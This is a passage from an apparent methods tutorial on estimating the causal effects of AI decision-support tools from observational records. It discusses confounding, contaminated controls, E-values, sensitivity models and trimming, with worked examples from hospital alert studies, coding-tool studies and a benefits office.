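Unconfoundedness is the assumption that both gaps are zero. If they are not, double robustness does not remove the bias, because it protects against an error in one of the two models and here both are already correct. Clipping and DR-BC do not remove it either, because they change only how the estimator treats the residuals, which average zero at every score. Trimming drops some cases but leaves the bias in the rest. In the earlier example with tidy and messy paperwork, the score is 0.5 and both gaps are −4 points, so the bias is −4 points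 and an assistant with no effect appears to cut errors by 4 points.

### Staff who act on what they see

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepCARS in a South Korean hospital. The software uses four vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions with an alert. These admissions formed the treated group, and the rest were the controls. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the treated group and 2.07% of the controls. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54.

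Both groups had the alert, so the ratio describes the effect of acting on it. Staff chose which alerts to act on, and their reasons could bias the result either way. They may have ignored alerts for patients who looked well, which would make acting seem less useful than it was. They may also have held back when they thought further treatment was futile, which would make acting seem more useful than it was. The regression adjusted for an early-warning score at admission, but not for how the patient looked when the alert came.

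Timing is also a problem, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed her, would fall into the control group. The percentages correspond to about 31 arrests among the controls and 15 in the treated group. If eight of the 31 happened before staff had a chance to respond, moving them to the treated group would erase the difference.

### Controls that use AI

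In studies of software projects, some controls may use AI without the researchers knowing. Larsen and Moghaddam identified AI use in Java projects from configuration files and from credits to AI tools in the commit history. Eight of their 90 matched controls (8.9%) had these signs of AI use during the study period.

If a share $c$ of the controls use AI, and it affects them as much as it affects the adopters, the control average moves by $c$ times the effect $\beta$. The comparison then recovers only

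$$\beta_{\text{obs}}=\beta-c\beta=(1-c)\,\beta,$$

so dividing by $1-c$ restores the full effect. Larsen and Moghaddam estimated that adoption lowered the density of structural flaws in the code by 6.7%, and the correction changes this to 7.4%. (The density fell because projects grew by 12.8% while the number of flaws hardly changed, so neither figure means that AI improved the code's structure.)

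The 8.9% is a minimum, because inline autocomplete leaves no trace in a repository. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a 2024 survey in which 63% of professional developers used AI tools. Putting 63% into the formula would raise the estimate to about 17%, but autocomplete probably does not have the same effect as an agent that edits whole files, so the formula no longer applies. The adopters may have used autocomplete too, in which case the study measures the effect of adding agents to autocomplete.

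Dividing by $1-c$ also enlarges any other bias in the estimate. If adopting projects were growing faster anyway, the correction would inflate that difference along with the effect of AI. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the result is no more certain. An auditor should drop the contaminated controls she can identify, or count them as adopters from the date of the first mark, and use the formula only for those she can't identify.

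### Advice on one case that changes the next

A judge who sees an algorithm's advice on every case may treat it differently from a judge who sees it on half of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this with a *responsiveness* $J$, the probability that a judge follows the advice when it differs from what she would have done. In their first version, $J$ rises with the share of her earlier cases that came with advice:

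$$J=b+a\times(\text{share of earlier cases with advice}).$$

Suppose that $b=0.2$ and $a=0.4$, and that following the advice every time would raise the detention rate by $\rho=10$ percentage points. If a trial shows the advice on a random half of the cases, $J$ is 0.4 and the measured effect is 4 points. If the court adopts the tool for every case, $J$ rises to 0.6 and the effect to 6 points. In general, such a trial understates the effect of full adoption by $a\rho/2$.

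If judges tire of high-risk warnings and respond less as they see more of them, the half-and-half trial instead overstates the effect of full adoption. Judges might also lose trust in the algorithm as they see it make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers in the Dane County trial by reshuffling which cases came with a score, and found no significant ones. Raji and Liu point out that reshuffling keeps the share at one half, and that share drives $J$. In simulations with the Dane County data, changing how advice was distributed among hypothetical judges altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. These simulations assume the behavioural model is correct, so they indicate how much the problem could matter but not whether judges behave this way.

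In an audit, caseworkers use the assistant on different shares of their claims, and nobody assigned those shares. An assisted claim may receive a different treatment from someone who uses the assistant all day than from an occasional user. The auditor can tabulate the estimated effect by each caseworker's rate of use, although heavy users may differ in other ways. Raji and Liu call for more trials that randomise between decision-makers as well as between cases. A small randomised holdout suffers less from this problem than an even split, because it barely changes how often each caseworker sees the assistant.

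Their model leaves out learning, since it assumes that a judge without advice decides as she always would have. If the assistant teaches caseworkers a check that they then use on unassisted claims, the error rate on those claims falls too. Suppose it falls from 20% to 18% on middling claims, and the error rate on assisted ones is 16%. The records would then show a gain of 2 points from opening the assistant, although the gain over an office without it is 4 points.

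### Records kept for a regulator

Sometimes the only data an organisation has on its AI system are those the law requires it to report. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines US reporting on self-driving vehicles. California collected reports of disengagements (interruptions of automated driving during testing) and the miles each company drove. The federal road-safety agency collects crash reports. Neither source was meant for comparing companies. Developers test on different roads, several crash reports may describe one crash, and the crash data don't include the miles driven.

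Lin and colleagues describe four ways such data fail to match the claims people make from them. The reported event may not measure the ability in question, the exposure behind the count may be unknown, the conditions of use may differ, and organisations may record different things.

Suppose a law required the benefits office to report every wrong decision made with the assistant. The regulator would receive 552 reports. If caseworkers used the assistant on 20% more claims the next year and its error rate stayed the same, the number would rise to about 662. The reports include no correct decisions and no unassisted claims, so an auditor could not calculate a propensity score, or even an error rate, from the reports alone. The auditor would need to get the other claims from the office's own case system, using the same definition of "with the assistant" as the reports.

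### Placebos and negative controls

No test on the records alone can confirm unconfoundedness, but some can show that it fails. Tjandra and colleagues recommend two. One replaces the real treatment with a synthetic one that has no effect. The other, a negative control, uses a real treatment that experts know has no effect. In both tests, the method should return an estimate near zero.

An auditor who assigns a synthetic treatment at random or according to the recorded fields can detect mistakes in the method, but not a confounder missing from the records. The PRAIM placebo may have the same limitation.

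An outcome that the AI could not have affected is more revealing, provided that the hidden factor does affect it. The office might check whether claimants missed a first appointment held before any caseworker opened the claim. Suppose 5% of claimants with tidy paperwork and 15% of those with messy paperwork missed it. Among middling claims, the rate would be 9% for those decided with the assistant and 11% for the others, a gap that the assistant cannot have caused. But with 2,000 claims in each group, the gap would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. If missed appointments were unrelated to paperwork, there would be no gap, even though the useless assistant would still appear to cut errors by 4 points.

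The usual placebo test for a staggered rollout uses a false start date. Larsen and Moghaddam moved each project's AI adoption date three months earlier and found no significant effect (p = 0.43), which makes it less likely that adopters were already diverging from the controls. The test can't detect other changes that coincided with adoption, and they acknowledge that adoption may have been part of a wider modernisation of the project.

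### Checking against a randomised sample

A randomised sample of the same kinds of case provides a direct check for unrecorded differences between the groups. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, test whether the effect estimated from such a sample differs from the observational estimate by more than chance. They tried this on a Tennessee experiment that had assigned 4,165 pupils to small or regular classes. They kept a random 200 pupils as the trial and selected from the others in a way that tied class size to the school's location and the pupils' scores. With location in the data, the estimated gain in test scores from small classes was 25.4 points in the trial sample and 29.6 in the observational one, and the difference was not significant. When they hid location, the estimates were 24.7 and 41.4, and the difference was significant.

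In the office, the standard error is 2.4 points for the randomised holdout of 1,000 claims and 1.8 for the untrimmed DR estimate, so their difference has a standard error of 3.0. A hidden bias of 4 points, more than three times the true effect, would produce a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result from a trial of this size is therefore weaker evidence for unconfoundedness than Liu and Xie suggest.

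They also report that the hidden factor's influence on the outcome does not affect the test's power. But their formula fixes the recorded factor's influence and the noise in proportion to the hidden factor's influence, so a stronger hidden factor increases both and leaves the power unchanged. In an office where everything else stayed the same, a stronger hidden factor would be easier to detect.

Both estimates must describe the same cases. If the auditor compares her trimmed estimate of −4.0 points with the holdout's figure for all claims, which should be near −1.2, she may blame hidden confounding for a gap that trimming caused.

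### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The *E-value* is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole estimate, over and above the recorded characteristics. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula

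$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)},$$

and an analyst whose risk ratio is below 1 first inverts it.

A confounder that is $u$ times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of the outcome by $v$ can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most $uv/(u+v-1)$. The formula for $E$ comes from setting $u=v=E$ and solving for the $E$ at which this bound equals the observed risk ratio.

In the paperwork example, the error rates of 16% and 20% give a ratio of 0.8 and an E-value of 1.81. Messy paperwork was 1.5 times as common among unassisted claims and multiplied the error rate by 3.5. The first association is weaker than the E-value, but together the two could bias the ratio by a factor of up to 1.5 × 3.5/4 = 1.31, more than the 1.25 needed to explain away the result. A hidden factor can therefore explain away a result even if one of its associations is weaker than the E-value, as long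 as the other is strong enough.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an E-value for DeepCARS, the software from the study above. It analyses 164,761 of 166,468 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals between January 2022 and June 2025, comparing patients admitted before each hospital introduced the alerts with patients admitted afterwards. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the software.

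In-hospital mortality was 1.26% before and 1.05% after, an adjusted risk ratio of 0.85. In a secondary analysis, Kim and colleagues matched patients within the same hospital and calendar year, which gave a ratio of 0.71 with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.89. Their E-value comes from this second figure. Since 1/0.71 is 1.41,

$$E=1.41+\sqrt{1.41\times 0.41}\approx 2.17.$$

The paper reports an E-value of 1.51 for the end of the interval closest to no effect. The same formula gives only 1.63 for the main result of 0.85. The matched analysis also covers fewer patients, because a hospital has both kinds of patient in the same calendar year only around the time it switched.

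An E-value of 2.17 means that a hidden characteristic could account for the whole reduction if it was 2.17 times as common among the earlier patients and multiplied their risk of death by 2.17. In a hospital, a risk factor that strong is easy to find. Among the earlier patients, 9.8% of those with sepsis died, compared with 0.9% of the others, a ratio of about 11. It is harder to tell whether something so dangerous became much rarer when the alerts arrived.

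The E-value doesn't include how many patients the characteristic must affect, but the auditor can calculate this. If a characteristic as deadly as sepsis affected 10% of the earlier patients and the software did nothing, that share would have to fall to about 4% among the later patients to produce a ratio of 0.71. A fall to 7% would be enough to produce 0.85. A fall of that size seems plausible over three and a half years, especially since the 2024 disruption to Korean healthcare coincided with almost the whole period after the switch at one hospital, which supplied 44% of the later patients.

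The published figures give two more reasons for caution. First, when the researchers ran the software on the earlier patients' vital signs, it would have issued alerts for 1.9% of them, compared with 1.3% of the later patients. The later patients may have been more stable to begin with, which would be confounding, or staff may have acted on rising scores before they reached the alert level, which would be a benefit of the software. Second, there were few alerts. A ratio of 0.85 implies about 170 fewer deaths than expected, but only 1,240 later admissions triggered an alert. If the software worked only through alerts, it would have had to save one in every seven of those patients. Recorded severity does point against the later patients having been more stable, since they had slightly worse organ-failure scores at admission and more sepsis. Kim and colleagues describe their findings as supportive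 rather than confirmatory and call for randomised trials.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, set no threshold for a reassuring E-value. They ask researchers to name the likely hidden confounders, report E-values for both the estimate and its confidence limit, and compare them with the associations of the recorded characteristics. They consider the method most helpful when there is one known hidden confounder, and doubt that researchers can answer the question at all from data with three or four important ones. Kim and colleagues name unrecorded severity, trends over time and the 2024 disruption as possible hidden confounders.

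An E-value depends only on the estimate, so a bias that exaggerates the effect also makes it look more robust. Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, simulated a treatment with a true risk ratio of 1.07. As they strengthened the link between the hidden factors and the recorded one, the IPW estimate rose from 1.09 to 1.15, which raised the E-value from about 1.41 to about 1.56. An E-value also doesn't cover other kinds of error. The ratio of 0.54 for acting on alerts has an E-value of 3.1, but counting eight arrests in the wrong group would still erase the apparent effect.

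Models that limit how far hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment are better suited to weighting estimators. *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (2025) reviews these models, which set the limit with a parameter $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma=2$, hidden factors can at most double or halve the odds that a caseworker opens the assistant on a claim with given recorded characteristics. In the office, 40% of the complex claims decided with AI went wrong. With $\Gamma=2$, errors and correct decisions could each have been between half and twice as common among the other 1,960 complex claims, had caseworkers used the assistant on them. Their error rate could therefore lie anywhere from 20% to 70%. (The upper limit is 70% because the share of correct decisions can at most halve, from 60% to 30%.) Even if there were no confounding among the non-complex claims,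 the ATE could be anything from a 5.1-point reduction in errors to a 4.7-point increase. To choose a plausible $\Gamma$, the auditor can leave out an important recorded field and see how far the estimated odds move.

### What the data can still identify

Without assumptions about how caseworkers chose, the ATE in the office could lie anywhere from a 61-percentage-point reduction to a 39-point increase. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide because the data contain only one of the two potential outcomes for each claim.

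Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, work out exactly which further assumptions would reduce the range to a single number. When overlap holds but unconfoundedness fails, they restrict the shape of the outcome's distribution. If every case has at least a 10% chance of either treatment whatever its potential outcomes, hidden selection can change the relative frequency of any two outcomes only by a limited factor. Two bell curves with different averages differ by an ever larger factor further out in their tails, so such selection cannot make one look like the other. This could help with an outcome such as processing time if the auditor knew the shape of its distribution, but not with error rates, because a yes-or-no outcome has no tails.

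When unconfoundedness holds but overlap fails, Cai and colleagues require outcomes that the auditor can extrapolate. With a strict threshold, as for the assistant's flag, the auditor can identify the ATE if expected outcomes are polynomial functions of the recorded characteristics. Otherwise, the auditor can identify only the effect near the threshold. When unconfoundedness and overlap both fail, Cai and colleagues offer one special case and do not pursue it further.

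### Are the extreme cases also the most confounded?

A caseworker who opens the assistant on a kind of claim where hardly anyone else does probably has a reason, which the records may not show. Medical researchers have worried about the same problem in studies of older patients, because frailty is hard to measure and can lead a doctor either to treat or to hold back. *Treatment Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* simulated patients who were treated contrary to prediction because of strong risk factors unseen by the analyst, and compared estimators after trimming those patients. Trimming reduces bias as well as variance if the hidden differences are concentrated among the extreme scores.

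Whether hidden confounding is worse at extreme propensity scores depends on how caseworkers choose to use the assistant. If a hidden factor multiplies the odds of use by the same amount on every claim, confounding need not be worse at the extremes. But suppose a caseworker opens the assistant when the sum of her recorded and hidden reasons passes a threshold, and the hidden reasons follow a bell curve. At a score of 0.5, assisted and unassisted claims then differ in the hidden reasons by 1.6 standard deviations on average. At 0.02, they differ by 2.5, because only a strong hidden reason can overcome such a low recorded tendency.

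The records fit two explanations of the 40 complex claims decided with AI equally well. Perhaps caseworkers used the assistant only when they were stuck, and such claims go wrong 40% of the time with or without it. In that case the assistant has no effect on complex claims, the true ATE is a 3.2-point reduction, and dropping the 40 claims removes a misleading comparison. Or perhaps caseworkers used it on the complex claims that looked easiest, of which only 15% would have gone wrong without it. In that case the assistant raised the error rate on those claims by 25 percentage points, and trimming would hide more harm than the untrimmed estimate shows.

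Forty files are few enough to read, so the auditor could mix them with 40 randomly chosen complex claims that caseworkers decided alone, remove any sign of the assistant and of the final decision, and ask an experienced caseworker to rate the difficulty of each. With 40 in each group, the difference between the average ratings would have a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so a gap of 1.6 or 2.5 standard deviations would be unmistakable. Rating every complex claim would let the auditor adjust for difficulty, though adjusting for another variable usually reduces overlap.
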